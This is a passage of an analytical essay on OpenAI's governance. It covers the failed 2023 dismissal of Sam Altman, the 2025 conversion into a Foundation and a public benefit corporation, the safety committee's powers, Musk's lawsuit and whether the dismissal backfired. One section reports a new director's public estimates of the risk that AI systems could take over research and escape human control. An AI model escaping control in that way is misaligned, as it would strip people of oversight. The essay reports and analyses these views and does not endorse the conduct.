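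Toner also disputes that the decision was hasty. She said the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes for the board, and that they discussed the executives' complaints "very intensively" over several weeks. By her account, the executives had told them there was no point in giving Altman feedback. This is compatible with Sutskever's judgement that the process was rushed, since the directors could have thought for a long time about whether to dismiss Altman without planning carefully how to do it.

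The directors' silence about their reasons is the hardest part to defend. In the 2024 interview Toner said she could not share all her examples, but did not explain why. Legal limits may explain part of it, since directors generally have to keep a corporation's confidences, and anyone who publicly calls a chief executive a liar risks a defamation suit. Altman had litigation in mind, since according to Field he texted Murati that weekend about whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". The executives had also confided in the directors about experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before.

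Those limits apply most strongly to Murati's screenshots and much less to what the directors knew firsthand, such as how they learned of ChatGPT's launch or what Altman had told them about McCauley's opinion of Toner. Six months later, Toner publicly described how the board learned of the launch and accused Altman of lying to other directors about her. The directors could probably have told the staff at least that much in November.

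### The argument that no board could have won

Toner and McCauley drew a broader conclusion in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives. They accept that some people in the industry are making genuine efforts to develop AI responsibly, according to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, but they think that the drive for profit undermines those efforts and that nobody can enforce self-regulation without outside oversight. Applied to OpenAI, an argument for their conclusion could go like this:

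1. A leading AI company needs more money and computing power than donors will give it.
2. The people who supply these things, and the employees who hold shares, gain when the company grows and lose when its board restrains it.
3. They can take away what the company needs faster than the board can replace it.
4. A board that seriously threatens their interests will therefore usually have to back down, whatever its legal powers.

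According to Lawfare, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argues that any internal check will fail unless some power in a lab's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. On paper, OpenAI's board was such a power, since it could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval, and it did. Tallarita's condition explains the reversal only if a counterbalance needs effective control as well as legal control, and it is not obvious what would give a board effective control.

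Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown, told MacLellan that the nonprofit structure had made sense for OpenAI's strategy but that "perhaps the pressure to monetize this technology is just too great". INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* faults the board for its limited experience and for failing to replace three departed members, but also contends that whoever chose the directors and the mission, probably the founders, had set the board up to fail. The three founders on the board were drifting apart, which put the outside directors in a very difficult position. The small board had to govern both a charity and a fast-growing business, and nobody on it had enough corporate experience to manage the relationship with Microsoft.

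Its claim that the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit is only partly right. This was true of McCauley, who joined in 2018, but Toner joined two years after OpenAI created its commercial arm and could see what she was taking on.

Toner and McCauley doubt that any company's internal arrangements can withstand the pressure for profit, whereas the INSEAD article blames a bad design and holds that there are always other solutions. Its example is the German engineering group Bosch, where a charitable foundation is funded by dividends from the company's shares and a separate trust holds the voting rights. OpenAI's founders could similarly have given the business its own board. Bosch shows that a company can separate voting rights from dividends, but it does little to answer the third premise. A trust that dismissed Bosch's chief executive would probably not have to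 worry that nearly all the engineers could move within days to a partner that already had a licence to Bosch's products.

### Whether one failure can support so general a claim

The directors' defeat is only weak evidence that no board could have won, because their attempt was badly executed. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that no board could have won and that a well-prepared board could have. This board was certain to lose in the first case and still very likely to lose in the second, say with a probability of 90 per cent, because it was not well prepared. By Bayes' rule, its defeat raises the chance that no board could have won from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent.

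Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, employees threatened to resign, and investors were reportedly ready to fund a new company. None of this required breaking a contract or winning a lawsuit, and they could have done it all to a more competent board. In that respect, Toner and McCauley's claim is stronger than a single failure would suggest. They also claimed only that self-governance is unreliable, which one serious failure can support better than it could support a claim that self-governance never works.

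Their emphasis on profit is less convincing. The coming share sale gave employees a large financial motive, but Rosie Campbell and Murati both gave other reasons for supporting Altman's return. Toner gave several reasons for the revolt, including people's attachment to their teams and their fear of Altman. She also said employees had heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company, when there were others. A charity with no investors could also lose its staff after dismissing a popular leader without explanation. Profit made the revolt at OpenAI larger and gave employees somewhere else to work, but the evidence does not show that profit alone caused the revolt.

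The two explanations also overlap, because directors had helped to build the structure. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, told the jury that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 Microsoft deal without adequately evaluating what it got in return (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was relying on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume. If he is right, part of the structure that looked unchangeable in November resulted from a poorly examined decision earlier that year, when all four directors who dismissed Altman were already on the board. It is unclear how much say they had in that deal.

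### Publishing the evidence on the first day

The most common criticism of the directors is that they should have explained themselves. Publishing their evidence on Friday would have weakened Altman's public campaign, which succeeded partly because nobody answered it. Employees with complaints might have found it easier to speak up, and others might have waited before signing a letter.

Publishing the full memo would have been risky. Its claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator was probably wrong, and Paul Graham could have denied it within hours. The claim about Brockman and Stripe was unverified. Altman's supporters could have used one or two errors to discredit all 52 pages. The screenshots would also have exposed Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge. A single page about events the directors had witnessed would have been safer, although Toner has pointed out that Altman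 always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident.

The directors' reasons did not persuade everyone who heard them. On Sunday night Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, and she kept working for his return. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* notes that the directors' arguments did not convince other key stakeholders either. But it adds that Nadella's support for Altman is ambiguous, because he might have seen evidence of lying and still decided that keeping Altman was in Microsoft's interest.

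Publishing evidence that Altman had misled the board would have had a limited effect. It would have given Thrive no new reason to complete the share sale, and might have made it more nervous. Microsoft would still have had its licence and the money to hire everyone. Employees who believed the directors' account could still have preferred a dishonest chief executive to the collapse of the company.

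### Securing Murati's support beforehand

Toner thinks Murati could have changed the outcome. She said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, not realising that "she was the wind". With Murati's support for the board, the revolt would have lost its first signatory, and the other executives would have found it harder to act as a group. The staff would also have seen that someone who worked with Altman every day agreed with the board.

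A few people's early choices can have a large effect on a revolt like this. Suppose that in a company of 100 people, 20 will follow the dismissed chief executive whatever their colleagues do. Another 30 will leave if at least 20 people go, 30 more if at least 50 go, and 17 more if at least 80 go. The remaining three will stay. Once the 20 loyalists leave, the total rises to 50, then 80, then 97. But if the interim chief executive's public support for the dismissal persuades five of the loyalists to wait until 50 people have gone, only 15 leave at the start. That is too few to prompt anyone else to leave, so the other 85 stay.

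The other 80 people have the same preferences in both versions, yet almost everybody leaves in one and stays in the other. That is a reason not to treat the 97 per cent who signed OpenAI's letter as proof that the directors could never have won.

But suppose a rich partner then offers everyone a job. Leaving becomes safer, so each person waits for ten fewer departures. The 30 people who now need only ten see 15 departures and leave too, which brings the total to 45. The next group, which includes the five loyalists who had agreed to wait, now needs only 40, so the total rises to 80 and then to 97. The interim chief executive's support is no longer enough to save the company.

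The directors may have had a chance to prevent Nadella's public offer, because he did not make it until Monday. If Murati had told Microsoft on Friday that she supported the decision and could keep the team together, he would have had less reason to prepare an alternative. But Microsoft could still have hired the staff later, and her support would not have protected the share sale.

If the directors had asked Murati in October to back Altman's dismissal, she would most likely have refused, and she might have warned him. In her deposition she stood by her criticisms of him but described them as "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead more clearly and stop undermining her, not to be removed.

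Even a refusal would have been useful, because the directors would have learned, while they could still change their plans, that the executive they meant to appoint disagreed with the appointment's purpose. They could have found an outsider before acting, or taken a less drastic step such as putting Altman on leave. Instead, they had to look for a new chief executive over a weekend when the company was in crisis, and at least two candidates reportedly turned them down.

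### Acting before the shares were valuable

Employees had much less to lose when OpenAI was smaller. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* quotes a Fortune report from earlier in 2023 that described OpenAI as a $27 billion company. At that value, a 0.01% stake was worth $2.7 million on paper, compared with $8.6 million at the price Thrive was about to pay. Before ChatGPT, the difference would have been even larger. If the board had dismissed Altman earlier, the staff's financial motive would have been weaker and investors would have had less at stake. But employees would still have been loyal to Altman, and at any time after 2019, OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft's computers.

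However, the directors could not have acted much earlier. The four of them had no majority until other directors left in 2023, and the two executives did not share their complaints until that autumn. The launch of ChatGPT, which created much of the company's new value, was also one of the events that had made the directors distrust Altman. This timing is the strongest point in favour of the structural explanation. When an AI company is young, its board can enforce a decision fairly easily but has less reason to make one. By the time the technology is powerful enough to worry the directors, it has usually also made the staff rich and attracted a partner that can hire them.

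The directors who fired Altman could have waited until Thrive had paid employees for the shares they were selling. With that cash in hand, employees would have had one less reason to need him back at once, although they would still have cared about the shares they kept. But by then Altman might have removed Toner and ended the majority the directors needed to fire him.

Pozner told MacLellan that the directors may have made the right call but undermined their own goals by executing it poorly. Wade and Bach (2023), two business school professors, similarly wrote that clumsiness does not mean the directors "were wrong". The directors' best chance was probably to put Altman on leave while a law firm investigated, have an outsider ready to run the company, and give the staff and Microsoft a page of specific reasons. They could have managed this that November, and it might have kept Altman out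 for weeks instead of days. It would not have stopped Microsoft from hiring the staff, so he could still have come back, but the directors would have had more time and a stronger position to negotiate his return.

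## Who has controlled OpenAI since the settlement

The settlement changed OpenAI's directors but not its legal structure. *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the crisis, judged that a structure designed to resist investors "now seems unworkable". OpenAI nevertheless kept it for almost two years. In October 2025 it switched to a more complicated one, which divides the old board's powers among two boards and a committee.

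### The board from 2023 to 2025

Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo were OpenAI's only directors for more than three months. Any two of them could have dismissed Altman, who had no vote, so he was formally easier to remove then than before the crisis. Guidelines that OpenAI released after the settlement also let the directors overrule any of his decisions. In *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*, Zeff interpreted this as including a decision to release AGI, though his headline qualified the directors' power with "If They Want to Be".

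Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review ended. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board now had seven members, and a majority still took four votes, as it had in November 2023.

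Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined the board in June 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor and senior executive at BlackRock, joined in January 2025. Simo left the board to run OpenAI's applications business. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* lists nine board members at the time of the October 2025 conversion, so a majority was five.

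These directors had far more experience running and advising large organisations than the people they replaced. A board like this is less likely to surprise its biggest partner or to be unprepared for how its own staff react. But only Kolter had made AI safety a main subject of his work. OpenAI said his research covered alignment and the robustness of machine learning systems, meaning how well they work when someone deliberately feeds them misleading inputs.

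In May 2024 OpenAI announced that the board had also set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, as chief executive, was helping to review his own decisions. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and the board gave it much stronger powers in a written resolution that OpenAI has not published.

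### The first plan and its critics

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have held shares but had no more power than any other minority shareholder. It could not have appointed the company's directors, dismissed its chief executive or stopped a release.

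OpenAI's case for converting was mainly financial. It said the new structure would let it raise capital and attract the staff it needed. Investors would get ordinary shares instead of stakes with capped returns, and the nonprofit would get a large shareholding to fund good causes.

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who supervises charities with assets there.

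In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Rosie Campbell, tried to influence the outcome by submitting a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company had used this structure to recruit and keep people like them.

The same month, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* made the legal objection that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to build AGI. If that is right, the directors could not justify giving up control over AGI just to raise more money to build it.

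OpenAI retreated in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain argued that this was not enough. Under the old operating agreement the mission took precedence over profit, but the directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance the two. The nonprofit could therefore appoint every director of the company without any of them being obliged to put the mission first.

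### What the attorneys general required

California published its conditions on 27 October 2025 and Delaware published similar ones the next day, when OpenAI completed the conversion. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business beneath it became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". OpenAI's critics were less pleased, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan.

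#### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation holds a special class of company shares called Class N common stock. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the word "sole" does not cover that power. The company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

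That would have been difficult at the conversion. The Foundation had 26 per cent of the ordinary shares, so the other shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their own 74 per cent to reach two-thirds of the total. Microsoft, with 27 per cent, could have blocked them by voting with the Foundation. Shareholders who remove a director also cannot choose the replacement, because the Foundation does. Not For Private Gain nevertheless raises the concern that shareholders could use this power against directors who take the mission too seriously.

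The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation can agree to give up these rights, but it must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to weaken them or to allow a change of control. This gives the attorney general time to object but no automatic veto.

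Class N separates control from ownership. Bracy points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board. She opposed the restructuring and thinks the securities regulator should look into this. The separation also helps the mission, because OpenAI can sell any number of new shares without diluting the Foundation's control.

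But the value of Class N depends on whom the Foundation's directors are loyal to. Not For Private Gain observes that if most of them are loyal mainly to the company, its main effect is to protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

#### Dismissing the chief executive

Since October 2025, dismissing Altman has required the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to law professor David Schizer's analysis of the new bylaws, which Shopifreaks reported. Altman's own vote does not count, but just over one-third of those directors can now block his dismissal.

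The Foundation can get around this rule by replacing the company's directors. If the Foundation's board wanted a new chief executive, it could remove company directors who disagreed until the others made up two-thirds of the company's board. The four directors used a similar method in 2023.

#### Stopping a release

The safety committee stayed with the Foundation, and Kolter stayed as its chair. The committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreement with California also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions.

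When the company's own directors decide such questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is the strongest of the new conditions and is stricter than the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors. It does not cover other decisions in which money and the mission might conflict, such as what OpenAI lobbies for.

The board of 2023 could also have stopped a release, because it had almost complete control of the company. But it had no committee for doing so and could not count on advance notice of a release, which it did not get for ChatGPT. Under the new rules, the committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. If the Foundation and the company disagree about which staff or research the Foundation reasonably needs to see, the Foundation's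 board decides.

This gives the committee more access to information but does not ensure that the information is accurate. If executives mislead the company's directors, as Toner says Altman did, Kolter receives the same misleading account. He is also a part-time director overseeing thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts so that it would not become a rubber stamp, and to publish the 2024 resolution that defines its powers.

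### What the nonprofit gave up

The conversion ended the nonprofit's general power to intervene in any of the business's decisions. The Foundation can appoint directors, approve certain major changes and veto decisions about safety, but the company makes all other decisions itself.

The nonprofit also lost its special role over AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, which in principle let the board keep the most powerful technology out of commercial use, but the exclusion has been removed. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss" because OpenAI had created its commercial arm to fund this kind of nonprofit control.

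In return, the Foundation got a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion at the conversion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Reports in 2023 had put its stake at about 2 per cent, but it was also entitled to all profits above the investors' ceilings, and nobody outside OpenAI can say what that right was worth. The Foundation received a warrant in place of that right, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, the company would have to be worth over $5 trillion by then.

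The warrant makes some sense as compensation, since it pays out in roughly the cases where the old profit caps would have mattered. But it also gives the Foundation a reason to want OpenAI to grow very fast and become one of the most valuable companies in history, and the people who decide whether to halt a release sit on the Foundation's board.

### The same people on two boards

At the conversion, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid fragmented governance. Critics thought it made the Foundation's powers nearly meaningless, since the directors would have to supervise, and if necessary remove, themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the two boards were virtually identical and that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". Robert Weissman of the consumer group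 Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

The nonprofit's board had fired the chief executive two years earlier, which weakens Weissman's point. The point fits the board that replaced it much better, at least as far as outsiders can tell. Outsiders can't distinguish a committee that quietly persuades a company to delay a model from one that approves everything, because neither leaves a public trace.

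The attorneys general responded to the overlap by requiring annual training for anyone who serves on both boards, given by outside lawyers and the company's compliance chief. The training seems unlikely to change how a director votes. They also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, which led to the most interesting appointment since the crisis.

Summers had resigned in November 2025, after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, head of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American bank BNY, to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the safety committee. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as an observer, without a vote. Until his appointment, Kolter had been the only Foundation director without a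 vote on the company's board, as Inside Philanthropy noted.

#### Whether anyone shares the former directors' outlook

D'Angelo, who voted for the dismissal, has been a director throughout. Kolter is a safety specialist, but until September 2026 no new director had ties to effective altruism or a public record of concern about AI catastrophe like Toner's or McCauley's.

Christiano, the former Open Philanthropy adviser and OpenAI researcher, has both. After leaving OpenAI he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government job he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

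Christiano's stated fears go further than anything the four directors said during the crisis. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI systems may soon take over AI research, that progress could then become extremely fast, and that people could permanently lose control of the result. He put the risk of this at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reported that by mid-November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent and said of the labs' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

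Publicly, Christiano does not share the old board's distrust of Altman. He wrote that the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking these risks seriously and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify, which would be a sensible standard even if he trusted its leaders completely.

His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which required at least two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. California's agreement called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. If "current" meant in office in October 2025, he does not count, because he joined later. This probably matters little, since a newcomer has fewer ties to the company's board than a director who has just stepped down from it.

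#### How many votes it would take now

The two safety specialists can help stop a model, but they cannot vote when the company's board decides who runs the company. If nobody else has left since the summer, that board has eight directors who are not employees, and dismissing Altman requires votes from six of them.

The route through the Foundation may take fewer outside directors. The Foundation's board has eleven members, so a majority is six. Kolter and Christiano could supply two of those votes, and four outside directors from the company's board could supply the rest. These six could then remove two of the other four outside directors from the company's board. Six outside directors would remain on that board, and the four who wanted Altman gone would be exactly two-thirds of them.

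This calculation assumes that a simple majority of the Foundation's board can remove the company's directors, which the agreement with California does not specify. It also assumes that four people who helped run the company with Altman would act together against him. The calculation shows that the two-thirds rule did not make him legally secure; his position depends more on who the directors are.

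### Ownership and the planned listing

At the conversion, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI Group and the Foundation 26 per cent, while current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. No later breakdown seems to be public. Bracy still gave the Foundation's stake as 26 per cent in July 2026, but each new share OpenAI sells lowers the percentage held by anyone who does not buy more.

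In June 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed with the US securities regulator to sell shares to the public but had not decided when to do so (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The next month, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, described a 2027 listing as possible. Anthropic listed before OpenAI, on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

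A public listing would not end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right comes with the Class N shares. It would add many shareholders who have never signed a document advising them to view their investment as a donation. They could vote to remove directors, and they could sell their shares if the safety committee halted an important model. The directors would know if the share price fell, but they would still be barred from considering it in that decision.

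### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

*Musk v. Altman* tested whether someone other than an attorney general can make OpenAI keep to its mission. By the trial in spring 2026, Musk, one of OpenAI's first donors, was mainly claiming that its leaders had breached a charitable trust by using gifts meant for a public purpose to build a business for private gain, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them, and he asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

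Schizer was Musk's expert on nonprofit law. OpenAI answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm when he expected to control it, and that he was now suing a competitor of his own AI company.

In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued after the legal time limit on his claims had passed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow the jury, but she adopted its finding and rejected the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

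The case therefore ended at trial without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so it is a poor precedent for either side. A donor who sued earlier might have got further, but few people who care about OpenAI's mission have given it money, and the rest would have even more trouble showing that they had a right to sue. Outsiders also need to learn of a breach before the deadline to sue, and much of the evidence in this case emerged only through the lawsuit.

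The attorneys general are in a better position because, unlike a donor, they do not have to show that OpenAI broke a promise to them, and since 2025 they have had specific commitments to enforce. California's agreement lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and a court in San Francisco settles any dispute. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the first report was due soon and set out what it should contain.

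But these officials have other work, and voters rather than OpenAI's beneficiaries choose them. Both spent months negotiating the current structure, so asking a court to change it would mean admitting that their own agreement had failed.

### Legal powers in 2023 and 2026

| Power | November 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The nonprofit's directors elected one another and controlled the companies beneath them | The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors |
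| Removing directors | A majority of the nonprofit's directors, without notice | The Foundation's board can remove the company's directors; so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, up to a third of the board a year |
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the nonprofit's board (four of six) | Two-thirds of the company's outside directors (probably six of eight), whom the Foundation can replace |
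| Stopping a model's release | The nonprofit's board, through its general control of the business | The Foundation's safety committee, through a specific right of approval |
| Mission against profit | The mission came first in every decision | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; elsewhere directors balance it with shareholders' interests |
| AGI | The board decided when OpenAI had reached it, and Microsoft's licence stopped there | Microsoft's rights no longer exclude it |
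| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Uncapped; the Foundation has ordinary shares and a warrant |
| Enforcement from outside | Attorneys general, under the general law on charities | Attorneys general, under the same law and the commitments of 2025 |

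## Whether the dismissal strengthened commercial control

Two years after the dismissal, OpenAI's investors could earn unlimited returns, Altman was back on the board, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had long since left. The fact that these changes followed the dismissal does not prove that it backfired. It backfired if it left the four directors further from their own aims than they would have been without it. They wanted a board that could supervise its chief executive and hold OpenAI to its mission. Whether they set that aim back depends on how much supervision there would have been if they had not dismissed Altman.

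### What might have happened without the dismissal

Without the dismissal, the board might have stayed divided, with Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever keeping their seats and Altman needing two of their votes to add a director. The four could also have used their majority more cautiously, for instance by electing experienced outsiders to the three empty seats before confronting him. Compared with either alternative, the settlement was a clear loss for them.

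Altman might instead have removed Toner and filled the empty seats with allies. He could then have had six of nine votes, counting his own, and the remaining critics would have had little chance of a majority. The critics won better terms than that in the settlement.

But Altman would have struggled to do this. Removing Toner would have left five directors, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have been the majority. Altman would have needed a vote from one of those three to appoint each of his first two allies. After that, he could have appointed the rest without their support.

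OpenAI's need for money might have produced much the same company a year or two later, whoever was on the board. In that case the dismissal affected only the timing of the changes and perhaps their terms.

| Without the dismissal | What the critics would have had | Effect of the dismissal by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The board stays divided | Four seats, and a majority when all four agreed | It backfired |
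| Altman removes Toner and appoints allies | Three seats in a lasting minority | It probably helped a little |
| The need for capital forces the same changes more slowly | Some say over the terms, for a while | It brought the changes forward, with an unclear effect on the terms |

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice between the first two rows. Suppose a director scores each outcome by how well the board can supervise the chief executive, and gives the settlement 40, a divided board 60 and a board of Altman's allies 25. If p is the chance that the divided board would have survived, leaving Altman in place had an expected score of 25 + 35p. This exceeds the settlement's 40 only if p is above about 43 per cent. If she gives the board of allies 35 instead of 25, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

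People can agree about everything that happened after November 2023 and still disagree about whether the dismissal backfired, because that depends on whether the divided board would have survived without it. No one knows how likely that was.

### What staff and investors learned

The argument that the dismissal backfired rests on more than the lost board seats. The reversal also showed staff and investors that they could defeat the board, and it discredited directors known for worrying about the risks of AI. As a result, OpenAI's managers met less resistance when they closed safety teams and restructured the company.

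The loss of the seats is documented, and it counts as harm if the divided board would otherwise have survived. It is also plausible that investors learned from the dismissal to worry about the board's power, because they did not seem to mind it before. Earlier in November, according to Semafor, Microsoft's president had argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than competitors such as Meta. Vinod Khosla, who later attacked the directors for their "religion", told a conference the week before the dismissal that people "get hung up on structure".

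The dismissal probably made investors more wary of the board's power. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the new investors could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. A much larger investment in 2025, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, would reportedly shrink if OpenAI did not convert by the end of that year. These terms are the best evidence that using the board's power gave others a reason to remove it. But investors putting in such sums would have disliked a cap on their returns even if the board had never dismissed anyone, and the reported terms do not show whether the cap or the board's power worried them more.

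Staff learned from the crisis that a company like OpenAI depends on people who can leave, and that employees can use this against managers as well as directors. That lesson was less favourable to commercial control than it looked in 2023. By September 2026 Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary pause that he hoped to coordinate with other AI companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this shift to employee resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures of security failures.

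### The damage to effective altruism

The crisis hurt effective altruism's reputation. A Semafor reporter wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Semafor called the crisis the movement's second major one in a year, after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent effective altruist who was convicted of fraud.

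Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to groups linked to effective altruism, drew a similar conclusion. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He also cited a prediction market in which bettors had come to expect that the episode was bad for AI risk. That forecast deserves little weight, because Tallinn was speaking before the settlement and nobody could later check what would have happened without the dismissal.

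It is harder to show that the movement's bad reputation changed decisions at OpenAI. None of the directors who joined in the following two years had ties to the movement, which is consistent with reputation having mattered, but a company that had just lost control of its board had other reasons to choose experienced executives. The stigma also faded enough for the OpenAI Foundation to appoint Paul Christiano in September 2026, despite his ties.

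### The safety departures of 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned at the same time. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI then dissolved the team after the two resignations and moved its remaining researchers to other groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

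Sutskever's departure is the easiest to connect to the dismissal, because he had voted to remove Altman and would have had to keep working for him. But in his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely under its current leaders, so he did not present his exit as a protest.

Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". But he dated the problem to "past years" and said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. He also said that his team had been struggling for computing power in recent months. His account therefore fits a longer decline in the priority given to safety, which may have worsened after the crisis. The team probably lost some bargaining power when Sutskever, its most senior advocate, fell out with the rest of the leadership.

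OpenAI closed another group, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to do research with fewer limits on what he could publish. The group had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for more capable AI. The connection to the dismissal is weaker here, since Brundage's stated reason could have applied at any large company. Researchers from a closed team may continue their work elsewhere in the company, but they lose a manager who can argue for their share of people and computers.

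Safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI long before the dismissal. The Amodeis left around the end of 2020, little more than a year after Microsoft began investing in the company. By 2022, OpenAI already needed revenue to keep Microsoft investing, which was enough reason to give products priority over research with no immediate commercial use, even without the failed dismissal.

### What became public because of the crisis

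The dismissal also gave outsiders information they would probably not have had otherwise. Musk might have sued over OpenAI's commercial turn anyway, but his lawyers had a much stronger reason to ask Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Murati whether Altman was honest because the board had dismissed him for a lack of honesty. Without the dismissal, Sutskever's memo might never have become public.

Journalists and former employees paid more attention to OpenAI as well. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and OpenAI dropped the practice. The same month, less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism, OpenAI announced the committee that now has the power to halt a release. The timing suggests OpenAI was responding to pressure, though the dismissal was only one source of it.

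None of this was a substitute for a majority on the board. Sworn testimony helps an attorney general or a journalist ask better questions, but much of it came out more than two years after the events, when OpenAI had already converted. The conversion would very likely have happened without the dismissal, because no group of donors could have paid for OpenAI's computers. A board that still included Toner and McCauley might have bargained over the terms. The attorneys general did so from outside and won real concessions, but Delaware's attorney general began her review because of the plan to convert, so the dismissal probably contributed little to those concessions.

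Safety-minded directors probably lost one or two years of influence because of the dismissal, though they might have lost it anyway. The dismissal may also have made investors more determined to get rid of the old structure. The evidence does not support the claim that the dismissal turned a company governed by its mission into one governed by profit.

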